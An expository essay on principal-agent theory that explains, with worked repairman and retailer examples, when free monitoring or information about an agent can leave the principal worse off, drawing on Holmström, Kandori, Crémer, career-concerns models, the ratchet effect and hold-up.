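# When more monitoring makes a principal worse off

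## Why free information should help a principal, and what has to fail before it hurts

A principal delegates a task and bears the result. An agent carries out the task and may have aims of its own. Examples include employers and employees, clients and lawyers, regulators and firms, and users and AI systems. Economists have studied this relationship since the late 1960s, mostly by asking how a principal who sees little of what the agent does can still get good work from it. In most of that research, better information helps the principal. A smaller body of work describes conditions under which it makes her worse off even though it is free. These results are surprising because they contradict the argument that free information should help her.

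### The owner and the repairman

A factory owner hires a repairman to keep a machine running. He chooses how carefully to service it. Care takes effort, and the owner doesn't see how much care he takes, so his choice is a hidden action. His type consists of the lasting facts about him that affect his conduct, such as his skill and whether he cares about the machine or only about his fee. If he knows these facts and she doesn't, economists call this a hidden type.

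The owner offers the repairman a contract under which his fee rises with the time until the next breakdown, and he is dismissed if the machine stops within a month. Her commitment is her ability to bind herself now to that response, even if she later regrets it. Suppose the machine stops after three weeks, in the middle of a rush order, when finding another repairman would take days. She would rather keep him and he would rather stay, so they agree on new terms. This is renegotiation, a change to an agreed contract that both sides have come to prefer. It benefits them both at that point, but a repairman who expects it has less reason to fear a breakdown.

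Monitoring is anything that gives the owner information about the repairman or his work. It can give her four kinds of information. She can measure the result by recording how long the machine runs, and observe his action with a camera over the workbench. She can learn about the circumstances from a sensor that registers which part failed or from a log of the power supply. She can learn about his type from a skills test or by asking his last employer why he left. This report uses "inspection" to mean monitoring of the agent's type, especially his motives.

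### Why she can always ignore it

Suppose the sensor comes free. Call the machine's running time x and the sensor's reading y. Without the sensor the owner chose among contracts s(x), in which the fee depends on running time alone. With it she can choose among contracts s(x, y). Every old contract is still available, because a contract may give y no weight at all, and a repairman who signs such a contract faces the old fee schedule and works as hard as he did before. The best choice from a longer list cannot be worse than the best choice from a shorter one:

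max over s(x, y) of her expected payoff ≥ max over s(x) of her expected payoff

Someone who decides alone can disregard a weather forecast without convincing anybody, but the owner has to convince the repairman that she will disregard the sensor. He has to believe this when he decides how hard to work, even though using the sensor may suit her later. The inequality therefore depends on her ability to commit to disregarding it.

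Commitment cannot hurt her either. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives the usual reason, which is that a principal who can commit can still do whatever she would have done otherwise. Write W for her best payoff with commitment and N for her best payoff without it. W is never below N, and W does not fall when she learns more. If free information lowers N, then W must exceed N once she has the information, so free information can hurt her only if she would gain from being able to commit once informed. Hancart shows that she would gain nothing if the agent has finitely many strategies and the principal's best payoff varies continuously with the terms she sets. The exceptions lie among cases where a slight change in terms makes the agent switch to different conduct and the principal's payoff drop abruptly as a result.

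All this takes for granted that the agent responds only to the terms of the contract, which will matter below.

### Holmström's theorem

The inequality allows the sensor to be worthless. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an extra signal strictly helps ("moral hazard" is the economists' term for the problem of hidden action). In his model the agent dislikes both effort and risk. The principal sees the payoff x but not the effort a, so any fee that rewards good results also makes the agent carry some luck. A signal y is valuable if a contract s(x, y) can make both parties strictly better off than the best contract s(x). His theorem is that a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative, that is, if it adds something about effort that x does not already contain. In the notation of his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), with a for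 effort, the signal is useless exactly when

f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(y | x)

The left side is the joint probability density of result and signal for a given effort. On the right, effort appears only in the first factor, so once x is known, the probability of a particular y does not depend on effort. The lecture gives the example of a householder whose precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it causes. The insurer should charge a deductible for the break-in and pay for all damage beyond that, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions.

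The repairman example is Holmström's own. If the owner could observe effort, she would pay a flat fee of 1/4 and get an effort of 1. If she sees only the running time, x, she has to pay (x/2 + 1/4)², which is 1/16 if the machine fails at once and 1/4 if it lasts for the average time. Effort falls to 1/2, and a weighted sum of the two parties' gains falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmström then let the machine also fail through a part the repairman does not maintain. If a sensor identifies the failed part, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. The sensor reduces the cost of inducing a little more effort (strictly, the multiplier on the incentive constraint) by a factor of 1 + a/k, where a is the average life of the parts he maintains and k is that of the other part. If a and k are equal, the sensor halves this cost.

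The proof shows that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and write into the contract. Tying the fee to a very noisy signal makes the fee more random, but if the bonus on y is small enough, the extra risk hardly matters to either party, while the extra incentive does.

Economists believe the theorem is the most robust result in the study of moral hazard, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, and some have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out. But its original proof needs technical assumptions, including that the agent has a single best level of effort under the optimal contract. Holmström himself thought this assumption was very hard to verify outside particular examples.

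He also noted that an informative signal may not help a principal who has limited herself in advance to a certain class of contracts, such as linear fee schedules or simple step functions. This restriction alone doesn't make the signal harmful, though, because she can still ignore it if she can commit to doing so.

### Kandori's theorem

Unlike the owner and the repairman, firms that collude on prices have no court to enforce their agreement, so they enforce it by threatening to stop cooperating. In *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Kandori (1992) asked how better monitoring affects such long relationships when all players see the same imperfect signal of past actions.

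"Better" has an exact sense here, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Let p(y | a) be the probability of signal y when the players take actions a. A second signal z is a garbling of y if someone could produce it by adding noise to y without looking at the actions, so that q(z | a) = Σ φ(z | y) p(y | a), where the sum runs over all y and φ is the noise. Let E(p) be the set of payoffs that the players can sustain in equilibrium with the better signal and E(q) the set with the garbled one. Kandori's theorem is

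E(q) ⊆ E(p)

The better signal makes new outcomes possible without ruling any out. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) restates this for any fixed discount factor, the number that expresses how much players care about the future. The reasoning is close to the owner's. Players with the sharper signal can agree on future rewards and punishments that average out to those they would have had under the blurred signal, and no player gains by deviating. They need no outside power of commitment, because ignoring part of the signal is itself an equilibrium. But the theorem only describes which outcomes players can reach, and better monitoring may add bad equilibria as well as good ones.

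It also has limits. Kim and Obara report that it fails in stochastic games, where conditions such as demand change between periods, unless the players are very patient. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, found exceptions in games of only two rounds when players can base their moves on their private memory of their own past moves.

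In one of their examples, cooperation in the first round gives each player 10, and player 1 could get 11 by cheating. The only equilibrium of a single round gives each player 3. If both could see all past actions, they would have to play that equilibrium in the second round whatever had happened in the first, so nothing would deter player 1 from cheating, and each would end with 6 over the two rounds. With a suitable noisy signal, each gets 13. Player 2 chooses at random between two equally good first moves, then picks her second move by combining her first move with the signal. If player 1 has cooperated, he cannot predict her second move and earns his usual 3. If he has cheated, the signal becomes correlated with her first move, and her rule leads her to a second move that leaves him with 1, so cheating gains him 1 in the first round and loses him 2 in the second. She doesn't know that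 she is punishing him. If she knew he had cheated, she would prefer a different move, so her ignorance commits her to the punishment.

### What has to fail

A principal may have ordinary reasons to monitor less that don't contradict either theorem. Cameras, auditors and tests cost money, and may be worth less to the principal than they cost. An owner who investigates only after a bad breakdown is saving money, which doesn't show that knowing more would have hurt her. Information may also leak. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, notes that if a mutual fund disclosed its holdings in real time, rivals could copy or anticipate its trades. He distinguishes this third-party problem from harm that comes purely from the agent's incentives, and only the second kind is at issue here.

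More information harms a principal most directly when she cannot commit to ignoring it. In Zhu's (2019) model in *Better Monitoring...Worse Productivity?*, a contract that works well collapses to zero effort when the principal privately receives an additional stream of noisy information about the agent. She could prevent the collapse by committing to disregard the stream, but nobody would believe her, because once the contract is running she gains by using the stream to press more effort out of the agent. He therefore insists beforehand on terms that leave her unable to punish at all. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) found a related loss, in which better information makes a promise not to renegotiate less credible. A principal may still be held to her word by something other than a court. Holmström observed in 1979 that labour contracts inside firms rarely mention monitoring,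 and that firms keep to the implicit terms to protect their reputation in the labour market. Economists use the term "relational contract" for an unenforceable agreement that both sides keep because they value the future relationship.

Incomplete or restricted contracts become dangerous in combination with this weakness. Clark and Li, in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A retailer, the principal, orders goods from a manufacturer at fixed prices. Demand will be high, medium or low with equal probability, and she can place a small order, a large order or none. A small order costs the manufacturer 2 and a large one earns it 1, so it will sign only if large orders are at least twice as likely as small ones. The retailer gains as follows:

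| Demand | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 20 |
| Medium | 10 | 9 |
| Low | 10 | 3 |

Suppose her forecast tells her only whether demand will be low. She places a small order if it is and a large one otherwise, for an average gain of (10 + 20 + 9)/3 = 13, and the manufacturer breaks even. She has no reason to misreport the forecast, since a large order brings her 14.5 on average when demand is not low. Now suppose she can forecast demand perfectly, but the manufacturer still has to rely on her report. At medium demand she would gain 10 from the small order and 9 from the large one, so she would claim that demand was low to get the small order. Because of this, the best contract the manufacturer will accept gives her the small order half the time at both medium and low demand, and her average gain drops to 12.

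Flexible prices would prevent this loss. If she pays 2 extra on a small order and gets 1 off a large one, she prefers the large order at medium demand, which gives her 10 rather than 8, and her payoff with the perfect forecast returns to 13. She lost because she could not commit to using the forecast honestly and the contract could not adjust the price to make up for that.

Contracts are incomplete in a more ordinary way when the principal makes decisions that no clause covers. She may use what she knows to promote the agent, replace him, or overrule his ideas. If she overrules his ideas, he has less reason to look for new ones. Prat therefore looks for harmful information in settings where contracts cannot depend on everything the principal observes.

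In his model, the agent cares what the principal will believe about the agent's ability. The desire to influence such beliefs is a reputation incentive (economists say "career concerns"), and it can change an agent's behaviour merely because someone is watching. A clause that stops the fee from depending on the camera footage does not help much if the owner will remember the footage when she decides whom to hire next year.

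In Holmström's theory, signals about the agent's action and about the circumstances are useful in the same way, because each helps to explain the result. His basic model has no hidden types, so both parties know each other's preferences when they sign the contract. Prat, by contrast, finds that the kind of signal matters, because seeing the consequences of an action benefits the principal, while seeing the action itself can hurt her.

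Monitoring may also change the agent's motives. Zhu includes intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, among the research areas in which a principal can know too much. If the repairman took pride in the machine and sees the camera as a sign of distrust, he may come to care less about the machine, and a promise never to look at the recordings will not restore his pride. To avoid this, the owner would have to choose not to install the camera, and the repairman would have to know that it wasn't there.

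## Knowing the agent's type can make the threat of dismissal empty

The owner of the machine can threaten to replace the repairman if it breaks down, but the threat makes him careful only if he believes she would carry it out. If she has found out that he is good at his job, she will want to keep him even after a breakdown, so he has less reason to be careful. Crémer's 1995 article is about this problem. A principal who can learn about her agent more easily may lose more from his weaker effort than she gains from the information.

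### Who knows what in Crémer's model

In the first of two periods, the agent's quality and his effort both raise the chance of a good outcome. The principal observes the outcome but not the effort. The agent also has private information about his own productivity. Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2011) single out this feature when they compare the model with their own in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*. The parties sign a contract, the agent chooses his effort, and the outcome follows. In the second period, the parties may renegotiate.

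Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, explains that a good agent has to work to show that he is good if the principal can judge him only by the outcome. If she also has a direct source of information about his quality, she can recognise a good agent even after a bad outcome. He then has less to fear from a bad outcome and less reason to work hard to avoid one. The best contract for a poorly informed principal does not survive renegotiation once she is well informed.

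Even a benevolent principal has this problem, because she still has a decision to make after the contract is signed. The parties renegotiate only if the agent is no worse off as a result, so a principal who waives a penalty is helping him. Crémer contrasts this account with explanations in which the principal misuses her powers.

### The repairman on trial

A numerical illustration, which is not Crémer's own, shows how large the loss can be. Unlike the agent in his model, the repairman here does not know how able he is. The owner takes him on for a trial year and then decides whether to keep him for a longer job. Half of all repairmen are able. The trial succeeds if the machine runs all year, which happens with these probabilities:

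| | Takes care | Shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Able repairman | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Unable repairman | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Taking care costs the repairman 1, and the later job is worth 4 to him. If the owner dismisses him, she hires another repairman from the same pool, who is able with probability 0.5.

Suppose first that she can judge him only by whether the machine works. Care raises the chance of success by 0.6 if he is able and not at all if he isn't, so by 0.3 on average. If success secures the later job, care is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to him and costs him 1, so he takes care. The trial then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A repairman who succeeded is able with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and one who failed is able with probability 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. He believes her threat to dismiss him if he fails because she would do better with a replacement, who is able with probability 0.5.

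Now suppose she learns from a free inspection at the end of the year whether he is able. She keeps him if he is and replaces him if he isn't, whatever happened to the machine. He no longer gains anything by taking care, so he shirks, and the trial succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

In return, she chooses better for the later job. When she judged by results, she kept the able repairmen who succeeded, and half of the replacements for those who failed were able too, so she ended up with an able repairman with probability 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. With inspection, she keeps every able repairman and replaces the rest, which raises the probability to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The improvement is small because, when the repairmen took care, judging by results was wrong about only one in ten. Had they all shirked, judging by results would have given her an able repairman with probability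 0.55.

The inspection raises the repairman's expected gain from 1 to 2. He keeps the job half the time with or without it, but with it he no longer goes to the trouble of being careful.

The owner would gain from the inspection as well if she could bind herself to keep a repairman only if he is able and the machine ran all year. Care would then raise his chance of staying from 0.15 to 0.45, which is again worth 1.2 to him, so he would take care. The trial would succeed half the time, as it did without inspection, and the probability of an able repairman in the later job would rise from 0.70 to 0.725. But this rule would sometimes require her to dismiss a man she knows to be able and hire a replacement who has only an even chance of being able. The repairman knows she would rather keep him in that case, so the threat of dismissal is empty unless she is bound by the rule.

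### When inspection still pays

Let S be the value to the owner of a successful trial. Let D be the value to her, over the whole of the later job, of having an able repairman instead of an unable one. Inspection without commitment loses her 0.3S and gains her 0.05D, so it pays if

0.05D > 0.3S, or D > 6S

One more year of the same work falls far short of this. Nobody has a reason to take care in a final year, so an able repairman would succeed with probability 0.3 and an unable one with probability 0.1, which makes D only 0.2S. The later job would have to last more than 30 such years. If pride in the work, or something else, kept repairmen careful after the trial, D would be 0.8S a year and eight years would be enough. Inspection is therefore worthwhile when the choice of who does the job afterwards matters much more than the trial itself.

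Crémer's article is about the cost of information, and with the same numbers, a fall in that cost can hurt the owner. Suppose each inspection costs k, and the owner decides whether to inspect after seeing how the trial went. If she expects repairmen to take care, one in ten of those who failed is able. She gains 0.5D by keeping an able repairman instead of replacing him, so inspecting one who failed is worth 0.05D on average. Inspecting one who succeeded is worth the same, because one in ten of those is unable.

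If k is above 0.05D, the cost commits her to not inspecting. The repairman can work this out, so the threat of dismissal holds. If k falls just below 0.05D, she inspects and he shirks. She loses 0.3S from the shirking, and the inspections cost nearly as much as she gains from better selection. She comes out ahead only if k falls by a further 0.3S. If D is less than 6S, she is worse off with free inspection than with inspection that costs too much to be worthwhile.

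The threat of dismissal can fail even when inspection costs somewhat more. If the owner came to expect shirking, she would learn less about ability from a failure, and inspecting failed repairmen would be worth about 0.22D. For any k between 0.05D and 0.22D, care without inspection and shirking with inspection are both equilibria.

An inspection does less damage if it often fails to reveal ability. Suppose it reveals ability with probability r, and otherwise she judges the repairman by the result. Care is then worth 1.2 × (1 − r) to him, and he still takes care as long as r is at most 1/6. Up to that point, a free inspection improves her choice of repairman without reducing effort.

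### Why a firm may buy from outsiders

Crémer used his argument to explain why firms don't produce everything themselves, a puzzle the economist Oliver Williamson had posed in 1985. A firm that buys a supplier could let both units carry on as before and step in only where this helps. By this reasoning, a merger could never make things worse, and firms would grow without limit. The reasoning resembles the argument that a principal can always ignore free information. Crémer objected that the new owner cannot keep out of the supplier's affairs once she has the power and the knowledge to step in.

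Crémer (2025), in *Vertical Integration*, the English version of a guide for managers that he wrote in 1995, calls one form of this "the second chance phenomenon". When an outside subcontractor delivers late and raises its prices too fast, many companies will replace it, even at considerable cost. When one of its own divisions does the same, a company looks into the reasons and tries to help. This takes relatively little effort because the company already knows the division's accounts and procedures. Auditing an outsider would require learning an unfamiliar control system while the outsider tried to make everything look as good as possible. The division's manager has weaker day-to-day incentives because he or she knows that failure will bring an investigation and some help. Crémer thinks the manager is less likely to become lazy than to give in more easily to the staff's demands or indulge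 in technical experiments.

The argument for outside suppliers holds only where the buyer can realistically leave. Crémer compares an oil well that ships its oil to a refinery by sea with one that sends it through a pipeline. Either side can find another partner when the oil goes by ship, but interrupting a pipeline costs both sides so much that a threat to cut off the flow deters nobody, even if neither knows anything about the other's quality. In such cases he expects common ownership to work better.

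It is hard to say how much of the difference between divisions and outside suppliers this explains. In the guide, Crémer calls econometric tests of organisation theory extremely difficult and says his most convincing support came from conversations with people in business. One rival explanation, from the economist Michael Riordan, is that an owner who controls a division's accounts cannot credibly promise its manager large rewards. Crémer considers the explanations compatible, so evidence that division managers are less driven than independent suppliers doesn't show that second chances are the reason.

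A second chance may also follow a warning from the agent. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied contracts for an agent who receives an early private signal of whether a project will succeed. The principal can get him to reveal this signal at no cost if and only if she will not intervene afterward in a way that affects the outcome. Intervention weakens the link between the agent's earlier effort and the result, which reduces his incentive to make that effort. The principal may learn less if the agent knows she will act on what he tells her. Crémer (2010), in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard*, found a related effect in a setting without hidden effort, where giving the principal less information can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what he knows.

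### Effort spent on proving one's ability

The repairman takes care because he wants to influence what the owner will believe about him, so his motive is a reputation incentive. Holmström gave the standard model of this motive in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, circulated in 1982 and published in 1999. In his model, no contract ties pay to results. Employers compete for the agent, so his future wage depends on how able they believe he is.

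Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, sets out a simple version. Output is the sum of ability θ and effort e, and employers see it with some random noise ε. Neither they nor the agent know his ability. Ability and noise follow normal distributions with variances σθ² and σε². The wage that employers offer is

wage = constant + σθ² / (σθ² + σε²) × observed output

The fraction is the weight that employers give to output as evidence of ability. One more unit of effort raises the expected wage by this fraction, so the agent works up to the point where the marginal cost of effort, c′(e), equals it:

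c′(e) = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

Employers expect this level of effort and allow for it in the constant, so it doesn't mislead them about the agent's ability. But if he did less, they would take his lower output as a sign of lower ability.

Suppose effort costs the agent e²/2, so that c′(e) = e. The efficient effort is 1, because each unit of effort adds one unit of output. If the two variances are equal, the agent chooses 1/2. If a test reduces the variance of ability to a quarter of what it was, he chooses 1/5. If the test reveals his ability exactly, he chooses 0. Noise in the measurement of output also weakens the incentive. In this model, an employer gets the most effort by measuring output as precisely as possible and knowing as little as possible about ability beforehand.

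The difficulty is similar here, although no principal threatens dismissal. To give the agent a reason to work, employers who know his ability would have to pay him less after a poor result, even though they learned nothing new about him from it. Any of them could then hire him away by offering what he is worth.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (1999), asked when full disclosure of performance gives the strongest incentives. By Rodina's account, they showed with examples that a more accurate measure of performance may fail to raise effort. They also argued that full disclosure does best when high output is a sign of high ability and effort raises output. Rodina shows that these conditions are not enough, because the argument holds fixed the effort that employers expect. They are sufficient if effort also makes output more informative about ability.

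Two kinds of task illustrate this condition. On a difficult task, anyone who shirks fails, and abler agents succeed more often if they work, so effort makes the outcome more informative about ability. On a mundane task, anyone who works succeeds, and ability matters only among those who shirk, so effort makes the outcome less informative. The repairman's job is closer to the difficult kind. If he takes care, the probability that he is able is 0.8 higher after a success than after a failure, but if he shirks, the difference is only about 0.31.

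Rodina also finds that the effect of partial information about ability depends on the task. In one of his examples, reputation incentives become stronger when employers are less uncertain about ability. The effect is clear only when employers know the agent's ability completely. Nothing he does can then change their belief, so he has no reason to work for the sake of his reputation.

### Ways to restore the incentive

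Performance pay is the most obvious remedy. Suppose the owner inspects the repairman and also pays him a bonus if the machine runs all year. Since care raises the chance of success by 0.3, a bonus of 10/3 covers its cost of 1. He earns the bonus half the time, so it costs her 5/3 on average. If she can lower his base pay by 5/3, she recovers all of it. He is then as well off as he was without inspection, and she gets both his care and the better choice for the later job.

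In this case inspection does no harm. The loss therefore arises only if something prevents such a contract. The repairman may have no savings to live on in a bad year, he may dislike risk, or a court may be unable to verify whether the machine ran properly. If the owner cannot lower the repairman's base pay, the bonus and inspection together beat the threat of dismissal alone only if 0.05D exceeds 5/3. Better information can also make promises of reward, such as a bonus, less credible.

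The owner could write into the contract that a breakdown ends the relationship. But if she finds after a breakdown that the repairman is able, she gains 0.5D by keeping him and he keeps a job worth 4, so neither will ask a court to enforce the clause. Crémer's guide treats an unenforced penalty as a renegotiation that removes a clause that hurts both sides. The clause would hold only if someone who gains nothing from the reprieve could insist on the dismissal.

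Renegotiation can weaken incentives even when nobody is uncertain about the agent's type. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) let the parties change the contract after the agent has acted but before anyone sees the consequences. By then the risk in his pay can no longer affect his effort, so the principal would offer to remove it. The agent foresees this, so she cannot get him to choose high effort with certainty, and in equilibrium he chooses his effort at random. Ohlendorf and Schmitz note that later work found exceptions, depending on which side makes the new offer.

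Ohlendorf and Schmitz study a principal who would like to threaten to end a project after a first failure. Everyone knows how good the agent and the project are. The agent has no money, so the principal cannot fine him, and replacing him midway would cost too much. If the project's potential return is high, she will want to continue after a failure, and the agent works less hard at the start because he expects a second chance. She may therefore prefer an agent known to be less qualified, because she really would stop the project if he failed. Inspection puts the machine owner in a similar position, since she may learn from it that a repairman who has just failed is too good to dismiss.

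A principal who hires many agents may carry out her threats to protect a reputation for firmness. Suppose the owner's rule is to keep only able repairmen whose machines ran all year, and that later repairmen will stop believing in the rule if she ever spares one who failed. Sparing an able man gains her 0.5D now, but with each later repairman she loses 0.3S in effort and gains 0.025D in selection. If D equals S, the losses on two later repairmen outweigh the immediate gain. If D is 6S, it takes about twenty. A reputation for firmness is therefore harder to keep when ability matters more. The reputation also depends on later repairmen learning what happened to earlier ones, which is more likely in a large firm or a small trade than between strangers.

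The owner may also worry that firmness is unfair to a careful repairman who had bad luck. A contract can allow for this by accepting excuses. Larmande and Ponssard (2014), in *Fishing for Excuses and Performance Evaluation*, analyse an agent who may be able to prove that circumstances caused a poor result and that his underlying performance was good. Gathering the proof takes time away from the work, so an agent who works is less likely to have it than one who shirks but happens to perform well anyway.

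For each event, their test divides the probability that it happens if the agent works by the probability that it happens if he shirks. If the ratio for a proven excuse is higher than the ratio for a good result, the contract should pay more for the excuse than for an unproven good result. If it lies between the ratios for good and poor results, the contract should pay something for the excuse, but less than for a good result. If it is no higher than the ratio for a poor result, the contract should ignore excuses.

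For example, suppose performance is good with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if he shirks, and the visible result matches performance nine times out of ten. The ratio is then 1.76 for a good result and 0.45 for a poor one. If working doesn't change a good performer's chance of having proof, the ratio for an excuse is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and the owner should pay more for an excuse than for either result. If working halves that chance, the ratio falls to 1, and the pay for an excuse should fall between the pay for a good result and the pay for a poor one. If working cuts the chance to a fifth of what it would be had he shirked, the ratio is 0.4, and the owner should refuse to hear excuses.

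These rules assume that the contract can set a separate wage for a poor result with a proven excuse. If it has to pay the same wage as for a good result, then in the middle range, whether to admit excuses depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Admitting them protects a careful agent from bad luck, which is worth more if he strongly dislikes risk, but it also lets more shirkers collect the high wage. If the principal cannot set pay below zero, she should refuse excuses more often, because admitting them can leave the agent a larger rent, which is a gain beyond his best alternative.

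Ability is not an excuse of this kind. An able repairman fails with probability 0.1 if he takes care and 0.7 if he shirks, so his failure is strong evidence of shirking. An unable one fails with probability 0.9 either way, so his failure reveals nothing about his care. A contract meant to encourage care would therefore penalise the able repairman for failing and forgive the unable one, but an owner thinking only of the later job would keep the able one and dismiss the unable one. A sensor that shows the fault lay in a part the repairman doesn't maintain gives her a better reason for leniency than a skills test does. But Larmande and Ponssard assume that the principal can commit to rewarding only what the agent has proved, and an owner who will keep any repairman she believes to be able does not follow that rule.

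## Better information can undo promises of reward

The owner who inspected her repairman could no longer carry out a threat, and she can have the same trouble keeping a promise. To earn a later reward, a repairman may work fast, pay for his own training or be careful in ways no court could verify. When the reward is due, she already has the benefit of what he did, and what she has learned about him may let her pay him less.

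### Harder targets for those who do well

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied this problem in a centrally planned economy. A planner sets a reward scheme for a firm, observes its output and then revises the scheme. If the firm produces a lot, it shows that it can, so the planner makes the next scheme more demanding. Managers who expect this will hold output down. This ratchet effect can arise in almost any long relationship between a principal and an agent. One of their examples is the efficient typist who is soon overloaded with work.

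A numerical example, which is not from the paper, separates the effect on the agent from the effect on the principal. An owner hires a repairman for two years, one year at a time, and each year she can give him a small job or a large one. He is equally likely to be fast or slow, and only he knows which.

| | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the owner | 10 | 13 |
| Cost to a fast repairman | 1 | 3 |
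| Cost to a slow repairman | 3 | 6.5 |

If she knew the repairman's type, she would pay a fast one 3 for the large job and a slow one 3 for the small job. She would gain 10 with a fast repairman and 7 with a slow one, which averages 8.5 a year.

If she doesn't know, she can let him choose between the jobs. The small job has to pay 3, or a slow repairman will refuse it. A fast one would gain 2 by taking the small job, so the large job has to pay 5 to attract him. She then gains 8 from a fast repairman and 7 from a slow one, or 7.5 on average, and the fast repairman earns a rent of 2.

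The owner would earn 15 by offering the same choice in both years. But a repairman who takes the large job in the first year shows that he is fast, and she will then offer him only 3 for it in the second. He will therefore take it in the first year only if it pays 4 more than the small job, which is 2 to cover the extra work and 2 to replace the rent he would lose in the second year. A slow repairman's extra cost is only 3.5, so at that premium he would also take the large job, then leave after a year. No pair of fees separates the two types, so her best option is to offer only the small job in the first year. She gains 7 that year and 7.5 the next, for a total of 14.5. She would earn the full 15 if she forgot the repairman's first choice before making her second-year offer.

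Inspection would not hurt her. A free inspection at the start would bring her 17. Even one at the end of the first year would bring her 16, because a fast repairman gains nothing by hiding what she is about to find out. She loses only when she has to learn his type from his choices, which he can change to mislead her. The planner in Freixas and colleagues' model is in the same position. With full information, the planner gets efficient output and leaves the firm no rent. The planner also does better in the second period when more of the efficient firms reveal themselves in the first.

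Whether a firm hides depends on what hiding costs it now and what rent it protects later. Freixas and colleagues find that efficient firms all hide if hiding is cheap, all reveal themselves if it is expensive, and choose at random if the cost is in between. A larger bonus per unit of output usually makes hiding more expensive, so the planner often pays a larger bonus in the first period than it would if the relationship lasted only one period. Sometimes the planner does best by offering terms that only efficient firms will accept and forgoing the others' output. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, find a similar choice in relationships that may last indefinitely. When both sides are extremely patient, a firm that thinks its worker is probably unproductive never learns whether he is, while a firm that thinks he is probably productive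 gets rid of the unproductive type at once.

With only two types, the owner could separate them if the parameters had the right values. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved that a regulator cannot fully separate firms whose efficiency varies continuously. The regulator sees only the cost of a project, c = β − e, where β is the firm's intrinsic cost and e is the manager's effort. If the first period revealed every firm's β, the regulator would leave no rent in the second period and ask for efficient effort, the level at which the manager's disutility from saving one more unit of cost is exactly one unit.

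A firm with intrinsic cost β could then pass itself off as one with β + dβ. It would meet its second-period target with dβ less effort, a gain worth δ · dβ in the first period, where δ is the discount factor. Its first-period loss would be only on the order of (dβ)², because a small move away from its best choice barely lowers its payoff. The firm therefore always gains from a small enough lie, whatever scheme the regulator offers in the first period.

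Laffont and Tirole also show that a regulator who could commit would offer the best one-period scheme twice, ignoring in the second period anything learned in the first. Freixas and colleagues suggest why planners rarely make such commitments. A successor may not feel bound by them, and long-term plans for many firms are costly to design. More monitoring can also make commitment harder, because a planner who expects other information about the firm, for example about its effort, would have to specify in advance how the scheme will respond to it.

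The owner doesn't need complete commitment, however. She could offer two-year contracts in the first year, either the large job at 5 a year or the small job at 3. Once she learns that a repairman is fast, she will want to cut his fee, but he can refuse, and she has no better job to offer him in exchange. With these contracts, she gets her 15. Similarly, Salanie and Rey find in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information* (1996) that one-period contracts can fail because of ratchet effects, while some limited commitment seems to be enough for long-run efficiency. Their earlier paper, *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation* (1990), shows that short-term contracts can do as well as long-term ones if neither side has relevant private information when they contract and payments are not too restricted.

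### When the agent has paid for his own ability

Free inspection helped in the example because the repairman could not change his speed. Suppose instead that every repairman starts out slow but can take a course that costs him 0.8 and has a one-half chance of making him fast. The owner cannot see whether he has taken it. The relationship lasts one year, and the jobs are the same as before.

Without inspection, a fast repairman earns a rent of 2. The course is worth 1 to him on average, so he takes it, and the owner gains 7.5. With free inspection, she pays a fast repairman only what the work costs him. The course is then worth nothing to him, so he stays slow, and she gains 7. She would gain the most, 7.7, if she could inspect and also promise a fast repairman 1.6 more than his costs, which is just enough to make the course worth taking. But once he has taken it, she gains by paying him less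 than she promised.

Economists call this problem hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth more inside the relationship than outside it, and the other takes the return once the investment can't be undone. If other customers would pay the repairman for his speed, the owner would have to match their offers, so the repairman would have a reason to train even under inspection.

Schmidt's *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (1995) uses hold-up to explain why a government might sell a firm. The manager can make an effort that raises the probability of low production costs. A government that owns the firm sees its costs, orders the efficient output and pays exactly what that output costs, so the manager gains nothing from low costs and makes no extra effort.

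If the government sells the firm to the manager, it no longer sees the costs. It has to leave a low-cost firm a rent R, or the firm would claim that its costs were high. The manager then increases his effort until

q′(e) · R = 1

which means that the last unit of effort raises his expected rent by exactly what it costs him. This is less than the efficient effort but more than he would make under state ownership. In return, the government gets too little output when costs are high, because it cuts the high-cost firm's output to make a false claim of high costs less attractive. The sale is worthwhile only if the additional effort is worth more than the lost output.

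A principal's ignorance can also make a threat credible. In *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization* (1996), Schmidt argues that a government with less inside information can credibly threaten to reduce subsidies when costs are high, which gives managers a stronger reason to keep costs down.

Riordan's argument about divisions inside a firm, which Crémer discussed in his guide, has the same basis. In *Vertical Integration*, Riordan (2007) writes that bringing a supplier into the firm improves information and so reduces the cost of bargaining, but makes hold-up worse for managers who become employees. He says it is an open question how ownership changes who knows what. Schmidt answers that the owner controls the accounts and can decide, for example, how to price internal transfers and depreciate equipment.

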